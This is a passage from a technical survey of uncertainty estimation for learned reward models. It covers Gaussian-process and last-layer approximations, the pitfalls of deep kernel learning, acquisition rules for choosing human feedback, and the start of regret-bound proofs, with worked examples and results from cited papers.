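M = σ²I + Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

v(x) = σ² φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x).

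Each outer product φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ is a d × d matrix that records the direction of one training embedding. The variance is small when an input's embedding points in a direction the training data covered well.

This model is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. Under the prior on w, the covariance between r(x) and r(x′) is φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), and any set of rewards is jointly normal because each is a weighted sum of the same normal variables. The Woodbury identity, which relates inverses of d × d and n × n matrices, turns the formula above into the usual Gaussian-process form.

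The earlier example shows the equivalence. If A has the embedding (1, 0), B has (0.8, 0.6) and C has (0.1, 0.995), the inner products of A with B and C are 0.8 and 0.1, as before. With σ² = 0.25 and one score for A, M is a diagonal matrix with entries 1.25 and 0.25. The variance of B is then 0.25 × (0.64/1.25 + 0.36/0.25) = 0.488, the same as the kernel formula gives. The variances of A and C, 0.2 and 0.992, also match.

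| Method | Matrix to invert | Operations to fit | Operations per new variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | n × n | n³ | n² |
| m inducing points | m × m | nm² | m² |
| s random features | s × s | ns² | s² |
| Embedding of d numbers | d × d | nd² | d² |

With 300,000 labels and m, s or d set to 1,000, fitting each approximation takes about 90,000 times fewer operations than fitting the exact method.

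The linear kernel makes strong assumptions. An input with the embedding (−1, 0) would get the same variance as A, 0.2, because under this kernel its reward is exactly the negative of A's. Doubling an embedding's length quadruples the variance, even if length is unrelated to how familiar the input is.

M has to be computed differently when the feedback consists of comparisons. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) measures uncertainty as a multiple of √(φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x)), and adds the outer product of each compared response's feature vector to M. This treats a comparison as if each response had been scored separately. A million comparisons of A with B would shrink the calculated variance of both rewards almost to zero, when the variance of A's reward should still be 0.9. Summing the outer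 products of the differences φ(a) − φ(b), weighted by how informative each answer is, would avoid this.

Their formula still measures how unfamiliar a response is, and they use it to restrain a policy (see "Training a policy when the reward is uncertain"). They justify the formula with a bound on the reward error, but the bound assumes an infinitely wide network and includes an unknown constant.

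*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation to a small output layer of about 512 parameters on a frozen language model and uses the resulting posterior to choose queries.

### The spectral-normalised Gaussian process

Regression on an embedding can detect an unfamiliar input only if its embedding is also unfamiliar. Learning to predict preferences doesn't require a network to separate inputs whose differences never mattered in training. The network might give a legal contract almost the same embedding as a cooking recipe, and the variance for the contract would then be far too low.

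*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) to address this. Xu and colleagues used SNGP for the preference model described in "Learning from comparisons", which takes a prompt and two responses together as input. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human comparisons. The embedding h is the model's final internal vector at the last token of the combined text.

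Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch distances. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. If the norm exceeds a chosen limit c, the method multiplies the matrix by c divided by the norm.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains why this also stops distances from collapsing. The residual blocks in modern networks add a correction to their input. If the corrections for two inputs differ by at most a fraction α of the distance between those inputs, the block multiplies that distance by between 1 − α and 1 + α, so it can't map two different inputs to the same output.

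The guarantee weakens with depth. With α = 0.1 and 32 blocks, a distance could shrink to 3% of its original size or grow 21-fold. A stricter limit would push the network towards copying its input and worsen its predictions. Xu and colleagues normalise only the linear output layer of each transformer block, so even the loose bound doesn't strictly apply to their model. Keeping the input vectors apart also doesn't ensure that distances between embeddings reflect differences in quality.

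The output layer applies random cosine features to the embedding:

φ(h) = √(2σₖ²/s) cos(Wh + b) and g(h) = φ(h)ᵀβ.

Here σₖ² is the prior variance of the kernel, and g(h) estimates the reward gap. Training adjusts β and the rest of the network in the ordinary way but leaves the random W and b fixed. After two passes through the data, Xu and colleagues froze the network and made one more pass to compute the posterior covariance Σ of β:

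Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, pᵢ is the predicted probability for comparison i, and τ sets the strength of the prior. This is the Laplace approximation again. A comparison with a predicted probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, while one with a predicted probability of 0.95 gets only 0.0475, because an answer that was already predictable adds little information.

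The uncertainty then scales down the output:

P(a beats b) = σ(g/u), with u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ).

A common choice for λ is π/8. If the estimated gap g is 2 and its variance φᵀΣφ is zero, the probability is 88%. With a variance of 4, u is 1.60 and the probability falls to 78%. Uncertainty moves the probability towards one half, but it never changes which response gets the higher probability, because u is always positive.

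Adding the uncertainty estimate reduced accuracy only slightly. On held-out comparisons from the same dataset, the model was right 79.3% of the time, compared with 80.1% for a standard preference model. On RewardBench the figures were 87.3% and 87.7%, and on the harder RM-Bench they were 68.0% and 68.7%. On both benchmarks, the model made more mistakes on pairs with higher uncertainty u, so u can help decide when to consult a stronger judge.

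SNGP approximates a Gaussian process by replacing the kernel with a finite number of random Fourier features and the posterior with a normal distribution around the trained weights. It treats the network that produces the embeddings as known exactly. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that SNGP matches the calibration of an ensemble while using close to the compute of a single model, but does not capture uncertainty about which of several very different networks is right.

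An ensemble captures some of that uncertainty because its networks start from different random weights. It also takes more memory, since policy training has to keep every reward model loaded. Sharing one language model and training only a small adapter for each member saves memory, but Zhang and colleagues point out that every response still has to pass through each adapted model. With five members, the estimated variance is also very noisy, for the same reason that five ratings give a poor estimate of the noise in a score. And if every member is overconfident far from the training data, the ensemble can be too. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* therefore recommends building ensembles of SNGP models. *RewardUQ*, discussed in "Testing whether the uncertainty can be trusted", compares several kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model.

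### Training the network and kernel together

Deep kernel learning trains the embedding specifically for the Gaussian process. The kernel is

k(x, x′) = k₀(h(x), h(x′)),

where h is a neural network and k₀ is an ordinary kernel, such as the squared-exponential. Training adjusts the network's weights, the length scale and the noise variance together to maximise the marginal likelihood. The hope is that the complexity penalty will prevent overfitting, as it usually does with only a few settings.

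Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, show why it can fail. Write C for the covariance matrix K + σ²I. If the overall scale of C is adjustable, multiplying C by a number c changes the log marginal likelihood to

−yᵀC⁻¹y/(2c) − ½ log|C| − (n/2) log c − (n/2) log 2π.

At the best scale, c = 1 maximises this expression, so yᵀC⁻¹y = n. The fit term is therefore −n/2 at the optimum for every kernel, and the log marginal likelihoods of fitted kernels differ only in the complexity penalty ½ log|C|.

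The easiest way to reduce the penalty is to make the inputs more correlated. In the earlier example with summaries A and B, the penalty was lower with a covariance of 0.8 than with 0.1, whatever the scores were. A kernel with one length scale can't reduce the penalty very far this way, because correlating everything would ruin the fit. A network with thousands of weights can rearrange the embeddings so that almost all inputs are highly correlated and the training scores still fit. A label for one input then reduces the variance for unrelated inputs, just as a longer length scale made the model more confident about the unrated limerick.

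Ober and colleagues saw this on a one-dimensional problem with 200 points. The deep kernel gave nearly every pair of inputs a correlation close to 1, and its estimate was jagged and very inaccurate outside the data. An ordinary network of the same design overfitted less. Different random starts also led to quite different solutions.

They then predicted people's ages from 23,708 photographs of faces. In the table, a higher log-likelihood is better, and a very negative one means the model was confident and wrong. The errors are on a normalised scale, and each result averages three runs.

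| Model | Test error | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.40 | −48.73 |
| Pretrained deep kernel, 100 photographs per update | 0.38 | −4.74 |
| Pretrained deep kernel, 200 photographs per update | 0.34 | −10.43 |
| Fixed pretrained network, 200 photographs per update | 0.23 | −5.36 |
| Ordinary network with sampled weights | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Deep kernel with sampled weights | 0.16 | 0.42 |

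Doubling the number of photographs per update raised the training objective, a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, from 1.03 to 1.43 per photograph. It also reduced the test error but made the test log-likelihood much worse. Someone checking only the test error and the lower bound would have missed that the model's confidence in its estimates had become less justified.

The experiments tested three remedies. Small batches help because their randomness keeps the network from fitting the objective too closely, but batch size becomes another setting to tune. Training an ordinary network first and then fitting only the Gaussian process removes most of the freedom to create false correlations. However, this method's log-likelihood varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 4.78.

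The most effective remedy was to treat the network's weights as uncertain too, by sampling many plausible sets of weights and averaging their predictions. On the one-dimensional problem, sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo removed the overfitting completely. That method needs the whole dataset at every step, so the team used a less computationally demanding one for the photographs, which adds random noise to ordinary training updates. With sampled weights, an ordinary network did almost as well as the deep kernel, so most of the gain on this task came from sampling the weights rather than from the Gaussian process. Sampling requires storing and running many versions of the network, which would take a lot of memory and computation for a language model.

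### A language model as a kernel for chemistry

Ranković and Schwaller (2025), in *GOLLuM*, used a language model as a deep kernel to search for chemical reactions with high yields. They described each reaction in words, turned the description into an embedding, and applied a Matérn kernel with α = 5/2. They trained the kernel, a projection layer and a small set of adapter weights inside the language model by maximizing the marginal likelihood.

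The method started from 10 reactions with low yields and chose 50 more to test, one at a time. The main experiments covered 3,955 reactions, divided among five products. With fixed embeddings from the language model T5, the search found 24% of the best 5% of reactions. Training the embeddings raised this to 43%, compared with 38% for a numerical description designed for reactions. Across 19 benchmarks, the method ranked first in half and second in the rest.

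Fixed embeddings did worse because a general language model is not trained to place reactions with similar yields close together. Across 14 fixed representations, the search tended to work better when the fitted length scale was longer relative to the typical distance between embeddings (a correlation of 0.92). Training moved high-yield reactions closer together and separated reactions that used iodides from reactions that used chlorides, which generally had lower yields.

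The method fits many weights to at most 60 labels, which could have led to the failures that Ober and colleagues found. Adapters may limit the overfitting because they restrict how far the language model can change. The long length scales were a good sign for fixed embeddings, but they are weaker evidence for a trained embedding, which can produce them by correlating everything. A search can also succeed with variances that are too small if it ranks the candidates well. A reward model that has to stop a policy from exploiting its errors depends much more on accurate variances.

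### Filtering in a small subspace of weights

Last-layer methods ignore uncertainty in the rest of the network, while a full covariance matrix for all its weights would be far too large. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, allow every weight to vary, but only in 200 directions:

θ = θ* + Az.

Here θ holds all the network's weights, θ* is a starting point, A is a fixed matrix and z contains 200 unknown numbers. The directions were chosen by briefly training the network on eight comparisons, recording how its weights moved, and taking the main directions of movement. Random directions worked about as well once there were enough of them.

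The method keeps a normal distribution over z with mean μ and covariance Σ, and updates it after each comparison with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects. Let p be the predicted probability that clip a beats clip b, and let y be 1 if the person prefers a and 0 otherwise. The filter approximates p as a linear function of z, with slope

H = p(1 − p)(∇R(a) − ∇R(b)),

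where ∇R is the gradient of a clip's total reward with respect to z, written as a row. It then computes

S = HΣHᵀ + V

μ ← μ + ΣHᵀ(y − p)/S

Σ ← Σ − ΣHᵀHΣ/S.

This is the calculation for a single noisy score, where the answer y is the score and V is its noise variance. The reward is also roughly linear in z near the current estimate, so the result is approximately a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the network's gradients.

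Zhou and Biyik set the filter's noise variance V to 0.07, but under the Bradley–Terry model the answer to a comparison between equally good options has a variance of 0.25. The filter therefore treats answers to close comparisons as about 3.6 times as informative as it should. Poor choices of V and the method's other noise settings led to overfitting or almost no learning.

Zhou and Biyik tested the filter on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 further comparisons in each and a reward network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The filter took about 12 minutes. An ensemble of five networks took roughly five times as long, a Laplace approximation over the whole network took 355 minutes, and Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer took 780. Much of the filter's speed advantage comes from using each comparison once, while the other methods retrained on all the data after every answer. When they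 limited the other methods' training to about as much computation as the filter used, the ensemble and the Laplace approximation failed to learn, and sampling worked but was still slower than the filter.

The filter predicted held-out comparisons better than the ensemble and about as well as last-layer sampling. In a calibration test on one simulated walking task, with only three random seeds, the filter had the smallest average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The ensemble did slightly better in that test on the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

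Using the posterior to choose comparisons gave no statistically significant improvement over choosing them at random. Nearly all the labels came from simulated raters, and none of the methods did well at predicting labels from a crowd of real people. For tasks with camera images, the team applied the filter only to the layers after a frozen image network. They haven't tested the filter on reward models the size of a language model, where 200 directions would cover a far smaller share of the possible changes to the weights.

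## Choosing which feedback to ask for

An acquisition rule uses the posterior to choose which input or pair someone labels next, much as a doctor orders the blood test whose result would most affect the diagnosis. Rules differ in how they measure the usefulness of a label, and choosing queries to learn the whole reward function quickly may be a slow way to find a good policy.

### Four acquisition rules

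Suppose a language model has written three jokes and a person will give one of them a score with noise variance 0.25. The three rewards are independent under the kernel, and earlier feedback gives the means and standard deviations below.

| Joke | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Information from one score | Mean plus two standard deviations | Chance of being the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
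| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.11 bits | 1.4 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.16 bits | 2.5 | 31% |
| 3 | −5 | 2 | 2.04 bits | −1 | 0.1% |

A threshold rule selects an input for labeling whenever the uncertainty exceeds a fixed level. With a limit of 0.5 on the standard deviation, it would select jokes 2 and 3 but not joke 1. The rule suits inputs that arrive one at a time because it doesn't need to compare candidates.

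Another rule maximises the information gain, which is the mutual information between the answer and the reward function. For a noisy score this is ½ log₂(1 + v(x)/σ²) bits, so the rule chooses joke 3, the most uncertain one. This suits someone who needs to know every reward, but it wastes a question if the goal is only to find the best joke, because joke 3 is almost certainly terrible.

Thompson sampling draws one reward function at random from the posterior and chooses the best option under it. It therefore chooses each joke with the posterior probability that the joke is best, which is 69% for joke 1 and 31% for joke 2.

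Optimism ranks the options by the posterior mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of two, it chooses joke 2. The score will either show that joke 2 is good or lower its upper bound, so that joke 1 ranks above it next time.

### Why the most unpredictable answer can teach nothing

With comparisons, the mutual information is

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)].

H is the entropy, which for a yes-or-no answer with probability p of yes is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now. The second measures the noise, which is how unpredictable the answer would still be, on average, to someone who knew the reward function exactly.

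Suppose raters have compared the two similar news summaries, A and B, 1,000 times and split evenly. The next answer is equally likely to favor either summary, so its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. But someone who knew both rewards would be almost as uncertain about the answer, so with σ² = 0.25 it provides only about 0.0007 bits of information.

Suppose a story and a poem have estimated rewards that differ by 1, and the variance of the difference is 1.8. The model gives the story a 75% chance of being preferred, so the answer is easier to predict than the answer for A and B. But it provides 0.43 bits of information, about 600 times as much, because the true gap could be large in either direction. A rule that always picked the pair closest to even odds would keep asking about A and B indefinitely.

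### Asking callers only when the model is unsure

*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) applied a threshold rule to a telephone system that recommended restaurants in Cambridge. The system learned its policy and reward model simultaneously from the same calls.

The Gaussian process works on a summary of each call rather than its words. Each turn becomes 74 numbers, which record what the caller probably wanted, how the system replied and how far the call had got. A recurrent network then compresses all the turns into 64 numbers. The team had trained this network on 8,565 earlier calls to reconstruct its own input, which required no ratings. Call length was one of the most prominent features of the summaries.

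From the 64 numbers, a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel estimates the probability that the call succeeded:

p = Φ( m / √(1 + v) ),

where m and v are the posterior mean and variance. If p was between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asked whether the caller had found all the information they were looking for. The answer updated the Gaussian process and also set the reward for the policy. Outside that range, the system used its own prediction as if the caller had given it. A successful call earned 20 points, and each turn cost 1 point.

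With m = 1.2 and no uncertainty, p is 88% and the system doesn't ask. With the same mean and a variance of 1, p falls to 80% and the system asks. However, the rule doesn't separate uncertainty from noise. If callers always split evenly over some type of call, p would stay near one half and the system would ask every time.

Su and colleagues trained three policies, each on 850 calls with paid crowd workers. Over the 2,550 calls, the Gaussian-process system asked for 454 ratings, 82% fewer than if it had asked every time. A comparison system asked every caller and treated every rating as correct. Between calls 400 and 500 the two had similar success rates, 91.7% and 90.7%. Between calls 500 and 850 the Gaussian-process system did significantly better, with 90.9% against 87.1%. They think this is because its noise model made it less sensitive to careless ratings.

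The experiment doesn't compare the threshold rule with asking the same number of callers at random. Some of the saving may therefore come from using a reward model in place of callers' feedback, regardless of which calls the model learned from.

The system's own predictions were also less accurate for failed calls than for successful ones. It relied on them for 2,096 calls. Callers considered 1,892 of these successful, and the model classified almost all of those correctly. But it also classified about half of the 204 failures as successes, and the system rewarded the policy for them. A threshold rule has trouble correcting such mistakes because it never requests feedback on calls with confident predictions. Requesting feedback on a few of those calls at random would help find the errors.

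### Choosing pairs of robot trajectories

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, used information gain to choose which two robot trajectories a person should compare. Their reward function depends on a few features of a trajectory, such as the robot's speed. Let d be the difference between the two posterior means and v the variance of the difference in reward. With c² = πσ² ln 2, a close approximation to the information gain is

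I ≈ h( Φ( d / √(2σ² + v) ) ) − c / √(c² + v) · exp( −d² / (2(c² + v)) ).

The formula printed here and in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* has c²/2 instead of c², which amounts to halving the noise variance in the second term only. With this error, a pair whose gap is known exactly and whose better option wins 84% of the time would score 0.23 bits instead of zero.

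The second term also favours questions that people find easy, since it penalises pairs that would be hard to judge even with known rewards. Comparing a trajectory with itself gets the lowest possible score. An earlier rule, which chose questions to eliminate as many reward functions as possible with each answer, could select that comparison.

The team tested the method on a simulated car, a robot that throws an object into baskets and a swimming robot, with up to 200 comparisons by a simulated person. In all three, information gain predicted held-out comparisons better than random choice did. This result depends on the test set, which the team chose to be diverse because most trajectories came from random actions and were uninteresting. They point out that with a much larger test set, random choice could have looked as good or better, because uninteresting trajectories would have dominated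 both training and testing.

They also compared the Gaussian process with a linear model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The Gaussian process did better when the true reward was quadratic. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, as expected. The Gaussian process caught up on the car, which had four features, and the throwing robot, which had two. On the swimming robot, which had ten, it was still behind after 200 comparisons.

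In the user study, ten people taught a real robot arm to play a kind of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9, and answered 15 questions from each method, plus five random ones for testing. They then rated each method's best shot on a nine-point scale.

| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
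| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

Both advantages of the first method were statistically significant, although the test had only 50 answers per method. The task was also hard for linear rewards, because the robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot, and a linear function of those is always highest at an extreme. The linear model could therefore never give the highest reward to a target in the middle. The comparison between chosen and random questions doesn't have this problem.

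When the goal is only to find the best trajectory, learning about bad ones is wasteful. Bıyık and colleagues tried a variant that always includes the trajectory with the highest estimated reward and uses information gain only to choose the trajectory to compare it with. At first, this variant found better trajectories than the original rule for the car and the swimming robot. For the car, the original rule eventually found better ones, probably because the variant had ignored regions wrongly estimated to be bad. The variant took 0.12 seconds to choose a question, compared with about 83 seconds for the original.

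Thompson sampling took only a few milliseconds but did worse than the other two methods on the car and, after enough questions, on the swimming robot. The team suggests that it tends to compare two trajectories with similar rewards, which makes the answers noisy. All three methods performed about equally well on the throwing robot.

### Learning only what separates the best policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) takes this idea further. Suppose a robot can fetch either a cherry and an apple or a cherry and some corn, and a pear is out of reach. To choose, it only needs to learn how much its owner likes the apple and the corn, because it will bring the cherry in either case and can't bring the pear.

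The general method compares the expected returns of two policies, where the return is the total reward. Let f₁(s) be the expected number of times that policy 1 visits state s, with later visits discounted if the task requires it. The expected return is then the sum of f₁(s)r(s) over all states, or f₁ᵀr. If w = f₁ − f₂ is the difference in visits between two policies, the difference in their returns is

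G₁ − G₂ = f₁ᵀr − f₂ᵀr = wᵀr.

Like a trajectory's total, this weighted sum of rewards is normal. Its mean is wᵀm, where m holds the posterior means. Its variance is the sum of wᵢwⱼ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) over all pairs of states, which gives

Var(G₁ − G₂) = wᵀΣw,

where Σ is the posterior covariance matrix of the rewards. A state that both policies visit equally often has a weight of zero and drops out.

The same algebra shows the value of a question. If the answer is y = aᵀr + ε, as for the totals in "Learning from totals and averages", its covariance with the difference in returns is wᵀΣa. The answer therefore reduces the variance of that difference by

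(wᵀΣa)² / (aᵀΣa + σ²).

Suppose the foods have independent rewards with variance 1, except for the cherry, which has variance 4, and that σ² is 0.25. The difference in reward between the two policies has variance 2. A rule that maximises information about the whole reward function would select a question about the cherry first, which leaves this variance at 2. Asking about the apple reduces it to 1.2, and asking about the corn as well reduces it to 0.4. A single question about how much better the apple is than the corn, answered with the same noise, would reduce it to 0.22.

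The full method, information-directed reward learning (IDRL), uses Thompson sampling to list policies that might be best, training one policy for each sampled reward function. It then finds the two policies whose difference in return has the largest variance and asks the question that would reduce that variance most. It can calculate this reduction before asking, as with any noisy score. For comparisons, IDRL treats a binary answer as a noisy measurement of the difference in reward so that the same exact formulas apply.

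In the clearest test, two simulated robots, one swimming and one four-legged, had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert scored 20 short clips. The table gives the regret of the resulting policies, which is the return they lost compared with a policy trained on the true reward.

| Rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the whole reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
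| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies trained only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions to maximise information about the whole reward function did no better than choosing them at random. Both methods used questions on parts of the corridor that didn't matter yet. IDRL began with clips near the starting point and moved on as the policy improved. It found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall.

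A run with this approach took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler rules. Training the candidate policies only once reduced this to 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one. The approach is worthwhile when labels cost much more than computing. In a driving task, its advantage over ordinary information gain was small.

Lindner and colleagues also built a version with a neural reward model and a Laplace approximation of its last layer, and tested it on eight simulated control tasks with 1,400 comparisons. On average it learned faster than a version that chose comparisons at random, but it did worse on a few tasks, including one with a running robot, and took about four times as long to run. They warn that a reward model trained this way might generalise poorly, since it learns only what matters for choosing a policy in one environment.

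### Choosing prompts and responses

For a language model, a question consists of a prompt and two responses. *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Mehta, Neopane and colleagues, 2023) simplifies the choice of question by selecting only one of the responses and drawing the other at random. The answer is then a noisy score for the selected response, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected score is the Borda function, the probability that a response beats a randomly chosen response to the same prompt. Kernel ridge regression estimates this function, and the kernel provides upper and lower confidence bounds.

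The rule chooses the prompt with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound of any response. Suppose one prompt has two responses with win probabilities in the ranges 0.6–0.7 and 0.2–0.9. The gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, because the second response could be much better than the first. Another prompt has responses with ranges of 0.75–0.8 and 0.1–0.7. Its second response is also very uncertain, but it can't beat the first, so the gap is only 0.05. The rule then optimistically tests the chosen prompt's response with the highest upper bound, while the final policy cautiously uses the response with the highest lower bound.

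On ten artificial reward functions, with up to 500 comparisons each, this rule led to lower regret than random choice. It also beat a rule that chose responses optimistically but prompts at random, so choosing the prompt mattered too. Each prompt and response in this test was a single number. "Bounds on how much feedback is needed" covers the theoretical guarantee.

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, adapted the method to language models, but without the kernel. They estimate uncertainty with dropout, by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the output changes. They draw one response in each comparison from the model as it was before preference training, because a random string of words would lose almost every time. The method trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a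 separate reward model.

Mehta and colleagues tested three models of up to 8 billion parameters on four datasets. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training labels, and GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. Questions chosen with their method generally gave higher win rates than random ones, especially later in training, and the largest improvement exceeded 13%. They describe the results as somewhat noisy because they could do only a few runs. They report win rates for a given number of labels but not how many labels the method saved.

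*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* stays closer to a Gaussian process because it uses a last-layer Laplace approximation. It chooses one response by Thompson sampling, then chooses a second to compare with it. For the second choice, it combines two scores using a weight α between 0 and 1. One score is higher for strong responses, and the other is higher for responses whose chance of beating the first is more uncertain.

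The main test was a mathematical function with a narrow curved valley, which is hard to optimise. In two dimensions, the last-layer method ended with 44% less error than an exact-kernel method. In ten dimensions, the exact method ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the last-layer method completed 4,000. Equal weighting of the two scores worked best in two dimensions. The approximation therefore scales better, but both methods chose their own comparisons, so these results don't show how many fewer labels the method needs than random choice. The team also tried the method on a small language model with 70 million parameters and reports that it used feedback more efficiently than ordinary RLHF.

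### Avoiding redundant questions

Developers of language models usually send annotators a large batch of questions at once. A rule that evaluates each question separately can fill that batch with near-duplicates. With σ² = 0.25 and no earlier feedback, a score for summary A, summary B, or limerick C provides 1.16 bits of information. Scores for A and C together provide 2.32 bits, but scores for A and B together provide only 1.94 bits, because a score for one summary also gives a lot of information about the other.

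A Gaussian process accounts for this overlap exactly. The information from a batch of scores is

½ log₂ det(I + K/σ²),

where K is the covariance matrix of the rewards in the batch and the determinant is smaller when they are highly correlated.

Fisher information gives a similar rule for comparisons. It measures how strongly the probabilities of the answers depend on the unknown weights of the reward model. If the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding φ, a Bradley–Terry comparison adds p(1 − p)δδᵀ to the Fisher information matrix F, where δ = φ(a) − φ(b) and p is the predicted probability that a wins. The rule chooses the batch that makes log det F as large as possible. One more comparison raises it by

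log(1 + p(1 − p) δᵀF⁻¹δ).

If F also includes the precision of the prior, δᵀF⁻¹δ is approximately the posterior variance of the gap. For a single question, the rule therefore picks the pair with the largest product of p(1 − p) and that variance. It doesn't keep picking A and B after 1,000 evenly split comparisons, because the variance of their gap is then almost zero.

This rule has a weakness: it calculates p from the best estimate alone. Suppose the variance of a gap is 1.8, and the estimate moves from even odds to a 95% chance that a wins. With the probit likelihood and σ² = 0.25, the Fisher information in the answer falls by 65%. The mutual information falls by only 22%, from 0.52 to 0.40 bits, because it allows for error in the estimate. Choosing pairs by Fisher information may therefore miss those on which the model is confidently wrong.

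Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, deal with redundancy differently. Their method, BAL-PM, adds two scores for each candidate question. One is the information gain, calculated from an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. If one member predicts a 10% chance that the first response wins and another predicts 90%, the average is 50% and the information gain is 0.53 bits. If both predict 50%, the gain is zero.

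The other score is higher for prompts in sparse regions of the embedding space and lower for those with many chosen prompts nearby. The method updates it after each choice, so picking one prompt lowers the score of similar ones for the rest of the batch. Neither score uses a Gaussian process, though the second depends on distances between embeddings, as a kernel does.

The experiments used real people's comparisons of summaries. With a pool of about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict held-out preferences equally well. The reduction was similar with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. For the same reward models tested on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training pool, the reduction was 68%.

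Choosing by information gain alone was no better than choosing at random on the Reddit posts, but it helped on the news articles. Only about 70% of the prompts in its batches were distinct, compared with nearly all of those in BAL-PM's. Melo and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving also found no benefit from information gain in 2022, using an ensemble of fully trained language models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* notes that choosing questions by ensemble disagreement made results worse on some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks in 2017.

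Redundant batches explain part of the Reddit result, but poor uncertainty estimates may also contribute. Selecting for diversity risks favoring nonsensical prompts because they are unlike everything else. The reduction in labels refers only to how well the reward model predicts preferences. Melo and colleagues did not train policies on their reward models, so it is unknown whether a policy would also need 33% fewer labels.

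## Bounds on how much feedback is needed

The label savings in the previous section apply to particular datasets and models. A regret bound is more general, because it limits how much reward a learner can lose on any reward function that meets certain assumptions. If x* is the best input and the learner chooses x_t in round t, its regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σ_t (r(x*) − r(x_t)).

If regret grows more slowly than T, the best input tried so far approaches the optimum, because its loss is at most the average loss per round.

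The bounds depend on the maximum information gain,

γ_T = max ½ log det(I + K/σ²),

where the maximum is over all sets of T inputs. The previous section used the same expression for the information in one batch of scores, so γ_T is the most that any T scores could provide. (The logarithms here are natural, which gives nats instead of bits.) If a few scores pin down the whole reward function, later scores add little and γ_T grows slowly.

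### What the bounds assume about the reward

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved the first bounds of this kind for common kernels under each of two assumptions. One is that the reward function is a random draw from the Gaussian-process prior. The other, which most later work adopts, is that the reward function is fixed and its norm ‖r‖ in the kernel's function space is below a known limit. Kernel ridge regression penalises the same norm.

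A limit on the norm restricts how much similar inputs can differ in reward:

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ ‖r‖ √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

If the rewards for the instructions "take two tablets a day" and "take ten tablets a day" each have prior variance 1, and the instructions' embeddings give the rewards a covariance of 0.99, the rewards can differ by at most 0.14‖r‖. If the true difference is 3, ‖r‖ must be at least 21, so a bound that assumes a norm of 5 doesn't apply.

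Under a squared-exponential or Matérn kernel, the assumption also rules out jumps, such as a reward that drops to zero as soon as an essay exceeds its word limit. For a finite list of responses, some finite bound on the norm always holds, but it may be very large.

Random draws from the prior are too rough to have a finite norm under these kernels, so neither assumption includes the other, and the bounds need a separate proof under each.

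### Why optimism has low regret

The simplest proof assumes N candidate inputs and a reward drawn from the prior. The learner follows the optimism rule from the previous section. In round t, it chooses the input with the highest upper confidence bound, m(x) + β_t s(x), where m(x) and s(x) are the posterior mean and standard deviation. The proof has three steps.

First, choose β_t large enough that every interval m(x) ± β_t s(x) contains the true reward in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ. A normal variable lies more than β standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−β²/2). Adding up these probabilities over all inputs and rounds gives

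β_t = √(2 log(π²Nt² / 6δ)).

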